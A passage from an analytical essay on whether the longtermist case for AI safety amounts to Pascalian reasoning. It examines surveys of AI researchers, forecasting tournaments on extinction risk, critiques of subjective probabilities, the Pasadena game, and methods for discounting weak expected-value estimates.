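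The strength of the reply depends on how firm the constraints are. Many people who accept them also think they can be overridden in an emergency, so that one may harm an innocent person to save a million. With 10²⁴ lives at stake, every decision that affects extinction risk is such an emergency, so the constraints are overridden in exactly the cases where Barak wants them to apply. To avoid this, a longtermist must treat some prohibitions as absolute or limit how much the far future can count.

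Leaving out future generations would not remove the difficulty either. A 10% chance that everyone now alive will die amounts to about 800 million expected deaths, enough for anyone who looks only at totals to excuse terrible things. Barak's rule is needed in this case too, and he does not suggest that it stops applying when the danger is near.

Barak's own argument partly supplies a more practical defence. If the distant effects of our actions are as chaotic as he says, nobody planning an atrocity for the sake of the future could have good grounds for expecting it to work, while the harm to its victims would be certain. Longtermists can use that argument against violence, but it also weakens their case for choosing AI safety over bednets, because a donor making that choice faces the same uncertainty about the distant future.

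## Are the probabilities in question tiny?

People who work on AI safety usually answer the charge of Pascalian reasoning by saying that the danger from AI is not improbable at all. Whether this helps depends on which of the longtermist argument's three probabilities the critic had in mind. The first is the probability that AI will cause human extinction or something comparably bad. The second is the probability that a given donation, career or law will prevent that catastrophe, which appears as marginal risk reduction in the formula for lives saved per dollar. The third is the probability that humanity will have trillions of descendants if AI does not end it.

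The argument involves three probabilities that can differ by many orders of magnitude: the chance of catastrophe, the chance that a given action prevents it, and the chance that humanity has a vast future. Greaves and MacAskill put the chance of catastrophe at 1 in 1,000 or more, but the chance that $100 prevents it at 1 in a trillion. Their illustrative credence that humans will fill the Milky Way is 1 in 10,000. A critic who calls the argument Pascalian may mean any of these probabilities, and replying that the chance of catastrophe is 10% addresses only the first.

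### The reply that the danger is large

Yudkowsky, who named Pascal's mugging, has repeatedly rejected multiplying tiny probabilities by enormous stakes. He argues that so many technologies could decide humanity's fate that some must have more than a tiny chance of doing so, and that people who care about the far future should work on those and ignore the rest. He thinks AI is the clearest case. This is a good rule for choosing between existential risks, but it is less useful to a donor choosing between AI safety and bednets, who might find that every way of helping the far future has only a tiny chance of success.

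Not everyone who worried about AI followed Yudkowsky's rule. In 2015 the journalist Dylan Matthews attended a conference of effective altruists, people who try to work out how to do the most good with their money and time. Some of them told him that reducing the danger from AI was enormously important however small the chance of success, which he recognised as Pascal's mugging. He objected that to justify giving $1,000 to an AI safety charity, one would have to know whether the gift's chance of saving humanity was nearer 10⁻¹⁵ or 10⁻⁵⁰, and that nobody could know this.

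Ryan Carey's *A response to Matthews on AI Risk* (2015) pointed out that Yudkowsky's own research group, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had rejected such reasoning years earlier. Carey also addressed Matthews's doubts, including whether human-level AI is possible and whether intelligence alone would give a machine power over people. Carey thought these doubts justified only uncertainty. Someone who is uncertain about a claim should put its probability "somewhere closer to 50%", while 10⁻¹⁵ would express extreme confidence that it is false.

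That is right about whether human-level AI is possible, but Matthews's figures were for the chance that a donation makes a difference, and nobody who is uncertain whether $1,000 will save the world should start near 50%. A reader who had also been at the conference made a similar point in the comments. The reader added that Matthews had accused only people he met, not the institute, of Pascalian reasoning, and had described them correctly. Another reader asked for evidence that anyone had a credible chance of changing the outcome. Carey replied that this was "harder", and listed a popular book, some theoretical results, several million dollars in donations and meetings with governments. He admitted that none of it yet showed how to make AI safe.

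Later versions of the reply address only the probability of catastrophe. The mathematician Olle Häggström worried that readers would take "nonzero" to mean "very small", so in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021) he added a footnote saying that he does not make arguments of the Pascal's wager type and that he puts the risk over the next hundred years near 10%. The philosopher Huw Price argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the less probable it must be before anyone may ignore it. In *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), he calls it a "reasonable point" that this principle might forbid almost anything if someone claims a big enough disaster, but he sets the problem aside because the claimed probabilities for AI are "very far from tiny".

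Yoshua Bengio gives the best-known version of the reply that the probabilities are not tiny in a July 2024 blog post, *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*. He grants that if extinction counted as an infinite loss, people would have to act on any probability of it, however close to zero. But he thinks the analogy with Pascal fails, mainly because "we are not dealing with tiny probabilities", and he cites a survey in which the median AI researcher gave a 5% chance of extinction-level harm. He adds that the losses need not be infinite, since AI could do great harm well short of extinction, and that an appreciable probability of a large but finite loss is an ordinary problem for decision theory.

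Earlier in the same post, Bengio argues without relying on the 5% that the stakes would demand attention "even if it were a low-probability event". A critic could fairly ask how low the probability could be. At 1 in 100, his reasoning would still be like ordinary reasoning about house fires, but at 1 in 10¹⁵ it would be like that of Bostrom's Pascal. His direct answer to the wager therefore depends a good deal on the survey.

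### Where the 5% comes from

The figure comes from AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley that has surveyed AI researchers about the future of their field since 2016. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) describe the round that Bengio cites in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. In October 2023 they wrote to everyone they could reach who had published in the previous year at any of six leading venues for AI research. Of the 18,459 people with working addresses, 2,778 (15%) responded. The invitation mentioned the future of AI progress but not risk, and the researchers offered $50 for taking part.

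Nearly all respondents answered two questions about outcomes of this kind. In the first, they assumed that machines will eventually do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and divided 100% among five possible long-run effects on humanity, from extremely good to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". For the second, each person received one of three wordings at random. The broadest was about how likely future advances in AI were to cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. Another covered only disasters that result from human inability to control AI, and the third added a limit of 100 years.

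| Outcome | Year | Respondents | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-run effect "extremely bad" | 2022 | 559 | 5% | 14% |
| | 2023 | 2,704 | 5% | 9% |
| AI causes extinction or disempowerment | 2022 | 149 | 5% | 15.7% |
| | 2023 | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Inability to control AI causes it | 2022 | 162 | 10% | 20.5% |
| | 2023 | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| AI causes it within 100 years | 2023 | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

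The median for an extremely bad outcome was also 5% in 2016, when the survey went to a smaller group. That group was not especially pessimistic. According to *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), its median respondent gave 25% to a good outcome and 20% to an extremely good one. In 2023, more than two-thirds of respondents still thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones.

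A disaster that happens because people cannot control AI is one kind of disaster that AI causes, so it can't be more likely than the whole class, yet its median estimate is 10%, compared with 5% for the whole class. Different people answered the two wordings, so no individual necessarily contradicted himself, but the difference between 5% and 10% evidently shouldn't be given much weight. The questions also cover more than death. Multiplying 5% by eight billion to get 400 million expected deaths treats permanent disempowerment as if it killed everyone.

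Worried researchers may have replied more often than others, since 85% of the people invited did not reply. Katja Grace, who led the surveys, addresses this possibility in AI Impacts' *FAQ* of October 2025. About 95% of those who answered any question reached the end, so few can have quit in annoyance when extinction came up. Only about one in ten said they had a particular interest in the social impact of smarter-than-human machines. The median was also 5% among those who had given the subject little or very little thought.

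This last result is good evidence that activists did not produce the 5%. It also weakens the case for treating the figure as expert testimony, because researchers who can hardly remember thinking about the subject give the same answer as everyone else. Bengio trusts the figure only "to some extent", much as he trusts economists' long-term predictions, and says it isn't enough on its own to settle policy.

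People might write 5% when they mean something far smaller. In a study connected with a forecasting tournament, college graduates gave estimates of existential risk nearly a million times lower when they first saw the odds of other rare events. Grace doubts that this explains the survey results. A researcher who thought the chance was 0.0001% and felt obliged to enter a whole number would enter 0 or 1, and many respondents entered figures well above 5%.

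The answers of 2,778 researchers therefore count heavily against one version of the Pascalian charge, which is that people in the field privately regard the danger as negligible. Richards and colleagues inferred this from those people's reluctance to bomb data centres. The participants who agreed to be named include Bengio and Vaden Masrani, one of the critics, although outsiders can't tell what either of them answered. A poll can't settle whether the probability really is 5%.

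### Surveys since 2023

AI Impacts ran another wave in 2024, but in October 2025 it still described the results as "coming soon". The main rival is a survey of more than 4,000 researchers by a team at University College London. Karanam's summary of it, *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, answers "Our survey suggests not". This can be consistent with the 5%, because a person can think a disaster has a 1 in 20 chance and still worry more about something else. Grace notes that the London survey had a response rate of 4%, although she is defending her own survey.

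Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed AI experts to find out why their estimates differ so widely, and found that those who knew least about AI safety were also the least concerned about catastrophe. Learning about the arguments may make people worry, or people who already worry may go and learn about them. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports the answers of an audience at a Harvard event on the subject to a version of the AI Impacts question. The median answer before the event was between 40% and 60%, but the audience was clearly self-selected, so this figure can't be generalized to other groups.

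Opinion among researchers seems to have moved by late 2026. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports a new poll in which more than half of the AI researchers surveyed favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced systems. When Grace and colleagues asked researchers in 2023 which pace of progress would make them most optimistic, about 35% chose a slower one and 38% a faster one. The questions differ, so the comparison is rough, and neither produces a probability estimate.

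In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance that AI "could kill all humans" within ten years at more than 10%, according to a BBC report quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Researcher Believes More Than 10% Chance AI 'Could Kill All Humans'* (2026). The same week Paul Christiano, another well-known safety researcher, spoke of a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term", as Chivers (2026) reported in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*. Both chose to work on the danger, but neither starts from a tiny probability and relies on the size of the future to justify concern.

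### One in a million

A large chance of catastrophe may leave an individual with very little chance of making a difference. Suppose that 10,000 people spend their careers on AI safety and together lower the chance of catastrophe from 10% to 9%. The average share of each is

0.01 ÷ 10,000 = 0.000001, or one in a million

This is an average, and the 10,001st person should perhaps expect less, if earlier arrivals have already taken the most useful work. Some of the work may also do harm. Matthews complained that the obvious way to study AI safety was to do more AI research, which might bring the disaster closer. Carey answered that people could also brief politicians, or advance safety techniques faster than raw capability. The formula should use the net probability, so a researcher with a 3 in a million chance of preventing catastrophe and a 2 in a million chance of causing it reduces the risk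 by one in a million.

The probability may be even lower. Greaves and MacAskill's figures, which they meant to be conservative, imply that $1 billion lowers the risk by 1 in 100,000. If a career in AI safety costs $5 million in salary and overheads, that gives each worker about a 1 in 20 million chance of preventing a catastrophe.

Gregory Lewis, who works on existential risks, argues in *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian* (2022) that people routinely act on odds of one in a million and that others praise them for it. A jet engine fails about once in 400,000 flight hours, and fewer than one flight in a million ends in a fatal crash because of it. Manufacturers nevertheless build aircraft that can land on the remaining engine, and pilots practise for a failure that most of them will never see, although skipping one briefing would almost certainly cause no harm. Astronomers also look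 for asteroids big enough to end civilisation, although Lewis puts the chance of such a collision at between 1 in a million and 1 in 10 million per century.

His other main example is voting. On one common estimate, a single vote in an election with *n* voters has between a 1/*n* and a 10/*n* chance of deciding the result. If one-in-a-million chances didn't count, nobody in a country with more than ten million voters could justify voting by its effect on the result. Carey had already quoted the effective altruist Rob Wiblin making a similar comparison with political campaigning. Wiblin put a volunteer's chance of swinging an American presidential election at between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10 million. People dispute whether campaigning is worth the effort, but Wiblin had never heard anyone reject it merely for combining a low probability with a high payoff.

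The comparison with aviation is inexact because airlines operate millions of flights a year. A precaution that saves one flight in a million will therefore save aircraft, and investigators can count them. Humanity gets one attempt, or at most a few, at surviving the arrival of very powerful AI. Insurance is a good precedent for acting on a small chance of disaster, but a poor one for acting on a small chance of making a difference. A homeowner may have only a 1 in 1,000 chance of a fire, but if there is a fire, the policy will almost certainly pay. In the example of the 10,000 careers, the chance of catastrophe is 1 in 10, but if catastrophe is coming, one worker has only about a 1 in 100,000 chance of stopping it.

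Lewis has a better argument, which doesn't need a close precedent. He estimates that crossing a road once without looking carries about an 8 in a million chance of injury. Anyone who ignored risks that small would never look, and if they crossed one road a day for eighty years, they would have roughly a one in five chance of being injured. Whether a probability is negligible therefore depends on how finely one divides up the activity, which is a problem for any fixed threshold below which probabilities stop counting. Yudkowsky makes the same point about AI. When a large project either succeeds or fails, each extra dollar must get only a tiny share of the credit, and he would call the project Pascalian only if its overall chance of success were tiny.

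This seems right. If a one-point reduction in the risk is worth 10,000 careers, it does not become worthless because 10,000 people must each decide whether to contribute. But the argument simply assumes that 10,000 careers would lower the risk from 10% to 9%. Airlines, by contrast, know that their precautions work because crashes have become rare.

Some people who generally accept expected value reasoning still think such odds are too low to justify devoting a career to the problem. In an online discussion among effective altruists, one participant supposed that almost no individual could lower the risk by more than about 1 in 20,000. The participant would not devote a lifetime to a religion for that chance of making the decisive difference, even with infinite bliss at stake, and so considered a career in AI safety Pascalian too. Another replied that people would enter a lottery with those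 odds if the prize were big enough, and that they vote and fight in wars. The first answered that voting takes an hour, and that devoting a whole working life to nuclear policy would also be Pascalian, while doing some work on it among other things would not.

On this view, the word "Pascalian" describes how much a person stakes as well as how long the odds are. Expected value theory does not make that distinction, but it matches how most people feel about gambling. A safety researcher draws a salary and may enjoy the work, so her sacrifice is the good she would have done otherwise. If she could have earned more elsewhere and given $400,000 to buy bednets, she gives up a near-certain chance to save about 100 lives for a 1 in 20,000 chance of saving everyone. Counting only the eight billion people now alive, that chance is worth 400,000 lives in expectation. But there is a 19,999 in 20,000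 chance that her work changes nothing and the 100 people she could have saved die.

### The chance of a vast future

People in AI safety seldom describe their work as pursuing a tiny chance of an enormous benefit. When a writer asked some of them in 2026 how likely humanity was to go extinct within ten years, they gave figures like 10%, 20% or 50%, and occasionally 99%. None of them put the chance at one in a sextillion and argued that the work was still worthwhile because septillions of future lives were at stake. The writer's own guess was about 1%, roughly the share of people with red hair, and probabilities of that size are not hard to reason about.

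But these are all estimates of the chance of catastrophe, not of how likely the people who gave them think their own work is to succeed. A reader also argued that critics who compare longtermism with Pascal's wager may accept that extinction is a real danger but doubt that the future would otherwise contain septillions of people. For them, a higher estimate of the danger makes the comparison more apt, because a species in great danger is less likely to have a long future.

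If humanity faces a 10% risk of extinction in every century, it has about 1 chance in 38,000 of lasting another hundred centuries, and will survive only nine more on average. Removing the danger from AI in this century would then save the people alive now and perhaps a few dozen generations, but not Bostrom's 10⁵² lives. A longtermist who wants to count the vast future has to believe that the risk is high now and will fall to almost nothing later. That may be true, for instance if people learn to control AI permanently, but it is an additional claim that surveys about the danger this century do not support.

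### What critics mean by "Pascalian"

Another participant in that online discussion described the pattern the argument tends to follow. A sceptic calls the worry about AI Pascalian, and an advocate answers that the probabilities are fairly large. The sceptic says that the percentages have no basis. The advocate names eminent scientists who share the worry, such as Hinton or Bengio, but by then neither side is listening, and the sceptic questions whose interests those scientists serve.

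The participant thought that such critics had always objected mainly to people seeking to change laws or gain political power on the strength of subjective beliefs with no clear connection to an empirical track record, rather than to the size of the number. Pascal's wager likewise requires no evidence about God, and anyone who accepts its premises must believe without looking for any. This diagnosis fits what Richards said about the palaeontologist and her dinosaur, and it explains why Bengio's 5% has persuaded so few of the critics.

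A reader of Lewis's essay proposed calling a probability Pascalian if somebody has more or less made it up and it could be wrong by many orders of magnitude. If astronomers had good statistical models showing that a new telescope had a one in a trillion chance of averting extinction, the reader would accept that figure, because well-understood mechanisms would support it. Another reader described estimating the value of a year spent on AI safety by multiplying five quantities, each uncertain by a factor of ten, so that the product could be wrong by a factor of 100,000. Lewis agreed that such uncertainty matters but preferred to account for it by adjusting the estimate. On this view, someone who finds the whole story outlandish should lower the estimate, by several orders of magnitude if necessary, and then act on the result.

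Lewis's method is consistent, but it won't satisfy a critic who thinks the size of the cut would be as arbitrary as the original estimate. Price's defence is that decisions about new technology always rest on rough expert judgement, since doing nothing is also a choice. His example is the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986 after cold weather stiffened the rubber seals in its booster rockets. NASA's managers had aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of disaster per launch, while its engineers thought the risk was nearer 1 in 100. Nobody had run a large trial, but as Price observes, the engineers were right to object to the launch.

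Yet the engineers who argued against launching that night had more than a probability estimate. They had designed the seals, had data on them, and could explain what the cold might do. Critics who say "Pascalian" in this sense are asking for similar evidence and explanation about AI, which raising the estimate of the danger from 5% to 50% doesn't provide.

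## Are the probability estimates good enough to multiply?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, have argued that the estimates are not good enough, at least for governments. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they ask readers to imagine that the two of them have announced an 80% chance of aliens landing on Earth within ten years. People would ask for the evidence rather than start preparing. Narayanan and Kapoor complain that people often forget to ask for it in the debate about AI, because a number looks like the result of a method even when it is a guess.

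Narayanan and Kapoor don't object to academics forecasting extinction, and they accept that the forecasts may help companies and other private decision-makers. But they argue that a government owes people a reason when it restricts their freedom. If it banned the open release of AI models because of a 5% or 10% risk of extinction, everyone who stood to benefit from those models could ask where that estimate came from. A forecaster might point to past cases, a theory, or a record of good judgement, but Narayanan and Kapoor think none of these works for extinction by AI.

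### Past cases and theories

An insurer estimates a driver's risk from the accident records of a reference class, meaning a group of similar drivers. Choosing the class always takes some judgement, but for car accidents a different choice might change the estimate by only 20% or so. The choice is harder for political events. No country had left the eurozone by 2015, but the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who studies forecasting, points out that forecasters could still treat a Greek exit as a failed negotiation or a forced currency conversion, both of which have many precedents. For extinction by AI, people have tried animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor respond that none of these cases shows whether anyone can build a superintelligent AI or would lose control of it, which is what people mainly disagree about.

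A good theory can make up for a lack of observed cases. Nobody has seen an asteroid end a civilisation, but astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate from them to the frequency of large ones. Data from nuclear tests help them estimate how large an impact would darken the sky and ruin harvests everywhere. This works because an asteroid is a purely physical system. For AI, some researchers have estimated how much computing power a human-level system would need by assuming that it needs about as much as a brain. That assumption is much less certain than any in the asteroid model, and even if it is correct, it has no bearing on whether people could control the system.

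Without past cases or a theory, a forecaster can rely only on judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor call the resulting probabilities "feelings dressed up as numbers", and support this with evidence from a forecasting tournament they consider the best of its kind.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the tournament from June to October 2022. It recruited 80 experts on AI and other global dangers, and 89 "superforecasters", people with unusually accurate records on short-range questions, mostly about politics and economics. According to Rose Hadshar's account, written with the institute, participants refined their forecasts in teams and wrote out their reasons over four stages. The organisers offered prizes for persuasive reasons because they wanted to see whether the two groups could change each other's minds.

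Nobody could be rewarded for correctly predicting human extinction in 2100, so for distant dates the organisers used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting what the other participants will say. The hope is that people who can't find out what other careful people think will do best by thinking carefully themselves. The questions counted humanity as extinct if fewer than 5,000 people were left.

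| Median forecast | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes extinction by 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% |
| AI causes extinction by 2050 | 0.03% | 1.1% |
| AI causes extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% |
| AI kills over 10% of humanity within five years, by 2100 | 2.13% | 12% |

The medians for extinction by 2100 differ by a factor of eight, and the estimates within each group differ even more. A quarter of the AI experts gave 12% or more, and another quarter gave 0.25% or less. A quarter of the superforecasters gave figures too close to zero to read off the organisers' graph. Narayanan and Kapoor also read the participants' written reasons and found them much like the speculation of ordinary people. Some participants worried that an AI might cool the planet because computers run better in the cold. Others thought it might look for resources in space and leave the Earth alone.

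Four months of discussion barely narrowed the gap between participants' forecasts. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest that participants looked for evidence to confirm what they already believed, as people may do when the correct answer will come too late for them to be embarrassed if they were wrong. The participants most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years, and they overestimated how worried the others were.

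The make-up of the groups may also have affected the results. Readers commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* noted that 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. About half of the experts dropped out, and those who stayed may have been unusually open to strange ideas.

By 2025, 38 of the tournament's short-range questions had answers, but they do little to show whom to believe about 2100. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, both groups had underestimated progress in AI, the superforecasters more badly. An AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. The superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance of this happening by then, and the experts 8.6%. Over all subjects, however, the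 two groups were about equally accurate, and people who did well on the short-range questions were neither more nor less worried about extinction than people who did badly.

That finding supports Narayanan and Kapoor's main claim, that nobody can tell which forecasts to trust. But it counts against their advice that anyone who does use the forecasts should prefer those of the superforecasters, who now have the worse record on AI.

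A smaller study by the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI risk. The worried group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical group at 0.12%. In the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger, the institute's research director, said participants spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on the subject and came to understand each other's arguments well. They then looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and might settle the disagreement. The best one they found would be expected to close the gap by about one percentage point.

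The two groups agreed much more about the next thousand years. The worried group put the chance of a wider set of disasters, which included AI killing half of humanity, at 40%, and the sceptics put it at 30%. Much of their disagreement was therefore about when the danger would come. Some forecasters who gave low estimates for this century still took the risk seriously. When the organisers of the main tournament asked participants how they would divide an extra $10,000 among existential risks, both groups gave AI the largest share.

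### Would a good track record help?

Superforecasters are identified by their forecasting scores. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a high score is not a good reason to trust a forecaster's estimates of rare events, because the usual scoring rules barely penalize overestimating the probability of such events.

The Brier score barely penalizes a forecaster for overestimating a tiny probability, even by a factor of 10,000. It squares the difference between the forecast and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If she gives 1% to an event whose real probability is one in a million, and it doesn't happen, her penalty is 0.01², or 0.0001. On a fair coin toss, even a perfect forecaster, who says 50%, gets a penalty of 0.25 because the toss is unpredictable.

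Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who answer separate sets of questions, with true probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1. The first always gives the true probability, and the second does the same but never goes below 1%. For the first to have a 95% chance of getting the better Brier score, each would need to make roughly a trillion forecasts. Under the logarithmic score, which depends on the logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome, each would need about a hundred million. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that this kind of error is "simply empirically undetectable".

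The conclusion is too strong. If both forecasters answered the same questions, most of the luck would cancel, and about 100,000 questions would be enough under either rule. Only one in a hundred of those would be about events with a true probability below 1%, so a test using only such events would need about 1,000 questions. That is a lot of work, but possible. The test would not show whether someone who is good at predicting bank failures and volcanic eruptions is also good at predicting extinction by AI. The missing reference class is again a bigger difficulty than the arithmetic of scoring.

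Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the logarithmic score pushes estimates up. A forecaster who gives zero to something that then happens suffers an infinite penalty, so if she is unsure, she has a reason to choose a figure towards the top of her range. More exactly, as they say in a footnote, she does best by reporting the mean of the probabilities she considers possible. If she thinks the risk is equally likely to be 1% or one in a million, the mean is about 0.5%. That may misrepresent what she thinks is typical, but an expected value calculation needs the mean, so the score doesn't make her estimate too high for that purpose.

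### Pascal's wager with finite losses

Like Richards and colleagues, Narayanan and Kapoor compare the case for prioritizing extinction risk to Pascal's wager, but they extend the warning to disasters that would kill billions without causing extinction. They say even a 1% risk of such a disaster would justify spending orders of magnitude more on prevention, and perhaps draconian measures such as stopping AI development.

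With eight billion people alive, a 1% chance that everyone dies amounts to 80 million expected deaths, and a one-in-a-million chance amounts to 8,000. The first would make AI one of the most important problems in the world, while the second would put it among the many hazards that safety regulators deal with every year. If forecasters can't tell these two probabilities apart, a government can't use the calculation to work out which situation it is in.

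Averaging the estimates doesn't solve the problem. Suppose an official gives 90% credence to the one-in-a-million estimate and 10% to the estimate of 1%. Her overall probability is then about 0.1%, or eight million expected deaths. Nearly all of those deaths come from the estimate she thinks is probably wrong, so whoever supplies the highest figure she is willing to take seriously more or less determines her answer. The largest scenario likewise determined the total in Greaves and MacAskill's estimates of the size of the future. Narayanan and Kapoor are right that this resembles Pascal's wager, although 0.1% is not a tiny probability and the stake is finite.

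Forecasts of extinction from AI are also hard to use in an expected-value calculation because they lack a natural baseline. One reader pointed out that the risk from asteroids has one, which is what would happen if nobody did anything about them. If people did nothing, there would be no AI, and companies already try to make their systems controllable because customers want products that work. So when someone puts the risk at 10%, it isn't clear how much safety work they are assuming, or how much further a new law would lower the risk.

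### Is the expected value of the future undefined?

In December 2020, Vaden Masrani, a graduate student in machine learning at the University of British Columbia, criticized the other large number in the longtermist argument, the expected number of future lives. He addressed an online forum of effective altruists as a friend who had become worried about their direction. *A case against strong longtermism* replies to an earlier version of Greaves and MacAskill's paper, in which a donor called Shivani has $10,000 to give. The money would save about three lives if she spent it on bednets, or 100 in expectation if she spent it on preventing a permanent world dictatorship, assuming the future holds a quadrillion people.

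Masrani thought the second number was meaningless. He wrote that comparing it with the first was like comparing 3 lives with "NaN", the code that a computer returns when a calculation has no numerical answer.

He starts from the claim that there are infinitely many possible futures. Someone might shout any natural number in the next minute, and each number makes a different future. When there are finitely many possibilities, such as the faces of a die, one can count the favourable ones and divide by the total. With infinitely many, the proportion depends on how one arranges them. An endless row of alternating black and white balls looks half black. If one rearranges the same balls so that two white ones follow each black one, the row looks one-third black.

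The part of Masrani's argument that relies on an infinite set of possible futures fails, because such a set can still have well-defined probabilities. Max Daniel, a reader, pointed out that counting is only one way to get a probability. A radioactive atom could decay at any of infinitely many moments, and physicists can still calculate the chance that it will decay in the next ten minutes. Other readers made a weaker objection, that the universe would end before anyone could finish saying most numbers. Masrani replied that he meant possible universes, and that nobody can be certain how long this one will last.

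#### The Pasadena game

Masrani's follow-up, *A response to the EA forum (part 2/4)*, added a stronger example, a gamble that philosophers call the Pasadena game. Someone tosses a fair coin until it lands heads. If the first head comes on toss *n*, the stake is 2ⁿ/*n* dollars, which the player wins if *n* is odd and loses if *n* is even.

| First head on toss | Probability | Payoff | Probability × payoff |
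|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | +$2 | +1 |
| 2 | 1/4 | −$2 | −1/2 |
| 3 | 1/8 | +$8/3 | +1/3 |
| 4 | 1/16 | −$4 | −1/4 |

The expected value should be the sum of the last column:

1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 + … = ln 2, or about 0.69

But this total depends on the order in which one adds the terms. Taking two negative terms after each positive one gives

1 − 1/2 − 1/4 + 1/3 − 1/6 − 1/8 + … = ½ ln 2, or about 0.35

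Reordering the terms can produce any total. The positive terms alone add up to infinity, and the negative terms alone add up to minus infinity. To get 345.68, one adds positive terms until the sum passes 345.68, then negative terms until it falls below, then positive terms again, and so on forever. The overshoot shrinks toward zero because the terms do. The definition of expected value does not require adding the terms in the order of the tosses, so the game has no expected value.

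Nobody offers this game, but Masrani quotes the philosopher Mark Colyvan on how it can still affect ordinary choices. Suppose you are choosing between pizza and Chinese food, and you think there is a tiny chance that you will play the Pasadena game after the pizza. The expected value of ordering pizza is then undefined, because multiplying an undefined quantity by a tiny probability doesn't make it defined. You therefore can't use expected value theory to choose between the two meals. You can't avoid this by setting the probability to zero if you think a rational person gives some credence to everything possible.

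The mathematics is correct, and it is a real difficulty for a theory that lets values grow without limit. But it gives no reason to prefer bednets, because a donor who buys them might also end up playing the Pasadena game, so the value of bednets is undefined too. One of Masrani's readers similarly argued that Shivani's bednets will also affect the distant future, so a fair comparison would be between NaN and NaN. The same reader thought the case for caring about the long term would survive a cap on the size of the future, and a cap removes the problem of undefined values.

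#### Dice and party guests

The most common reply to Masrani was that his argument "proves too much", because it would also rule out probabilities that everybody accepts. Elliott Thornley observed that there are infinitely many ways to roll a die, since someone might shout any number while it is in the air, yet the chance of rolling a 1 is still one in six. Daniel said that on Masrani's reasoning he could not estimate how many guests would come to his Christmas party the next day. He can do so by ignoring what people may shout and thinking only about the number of guests. A longtermist can likewise ignore nearly everything about the year one trillion except how many people are alive.

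Masrani answered by treating probabilities as instruments, rather than as descriptions of the world or of what a rational person must believe. On this view, we assign 1/6 to each face of a die because that is useful, and we might choose different numbers if the die fell in sand. Nobody has to give the Pasadena game any probability. A longtermist may assume that the game will never happen and that the future is vast in expectation, but then has to show that these assumptions are better than anyone else's. That requires data, or a physical theory that justifies the probabilities, and Masrani thinks longtermists have neither. They can't have data about the next billion years. He also thinks a theory of society's long-term future is impossible, for a reason that goes back to the philosopher Karl Popper, who argued that nobody can predict a future discovery without already having made it.

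The dice and party-guest examples show that mathematics alone does not rule out estimating the size of the future. But Masrani is right that such estimates lack feedback. A host who expects twenty guests finds out at the party whether he was right and gets better at guessing after a few parties, but no one can check or improve an estimate of 10²⁴ future lives this way. Daniel nearly concedes this when he says that finding the right probabilities may be prohibitively hard in longtermist cases, and that whether it is so is an empirical question.

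But Masrani asks too much if he means that people may never weigh chances without data or a physical theory. Governments have to decide about new weapons and currencies before the effects of these are on record, and it would be odd to forbid them to consider which outcomes are more likely. His more modest rule, that one should never compare a guess directly with a measurement, is a sensible warning, but Shivani still has to choose between the two charities.

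### Shrinking weak estimates

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, had proposed a way of making such comparisons in a 2011 blog post, *Why we can't take expected value estimates literally*. He suggested treating an estimate as a noisy measurement and combining it with a prior, which is what one would have expected before seeing the estimate. The noisier the measurement, the closer the result should stay to the prior. If both follow a bell curve, the formula is

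adjusted value = prior + (estimate − prior) × *P*² ÷ (*P*² + *E*²)

where *P* is the standard deviation of the prior and *E* is that of the error in the estimate.

Suppose that past experience leads a donor to expect a $50,000 grant to save 10 lives, with a standard deviation of 10. A charity then presents a calculation showing that its project would save 1,000. If the calculation rests on careful trials and its error has a standard deviation of only 10 lives, the donor should expect

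10 + 990 × 100 ÷ (100 + 100) = 505 lives

If it multiplies several guesses together and the error is more like 1,000 lives, she should expect

10 + 990 × 100 ÷ (100 + 1,000,000) = about 10.1 lives

The weak calculation has hardly changed her mind. Promising a million lives would not help the charity either, if the likely error also rose to a million. The adjusted value would then be 10.0001, slightly lower than before. Karnofsky saw this as an answer to Pascal's mugging, because a mugger who raises his offer without giving more evidence does not make his case any stronger.

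The answer depends heavily on using a bell curve as the prior, which makes extreme values almost impossible. A project that saves 1,000 lives would be 99 standard deviations above the donor's average. Yet eradicating smallpox cost a few hundred million dollars and has saved tens of millions of lives, or thousands of lives per $50,000. To account for cases like smallpox, the donor should use a prior that gives extraordinary successes a higher probability, and a large estimate then shrinks much less.

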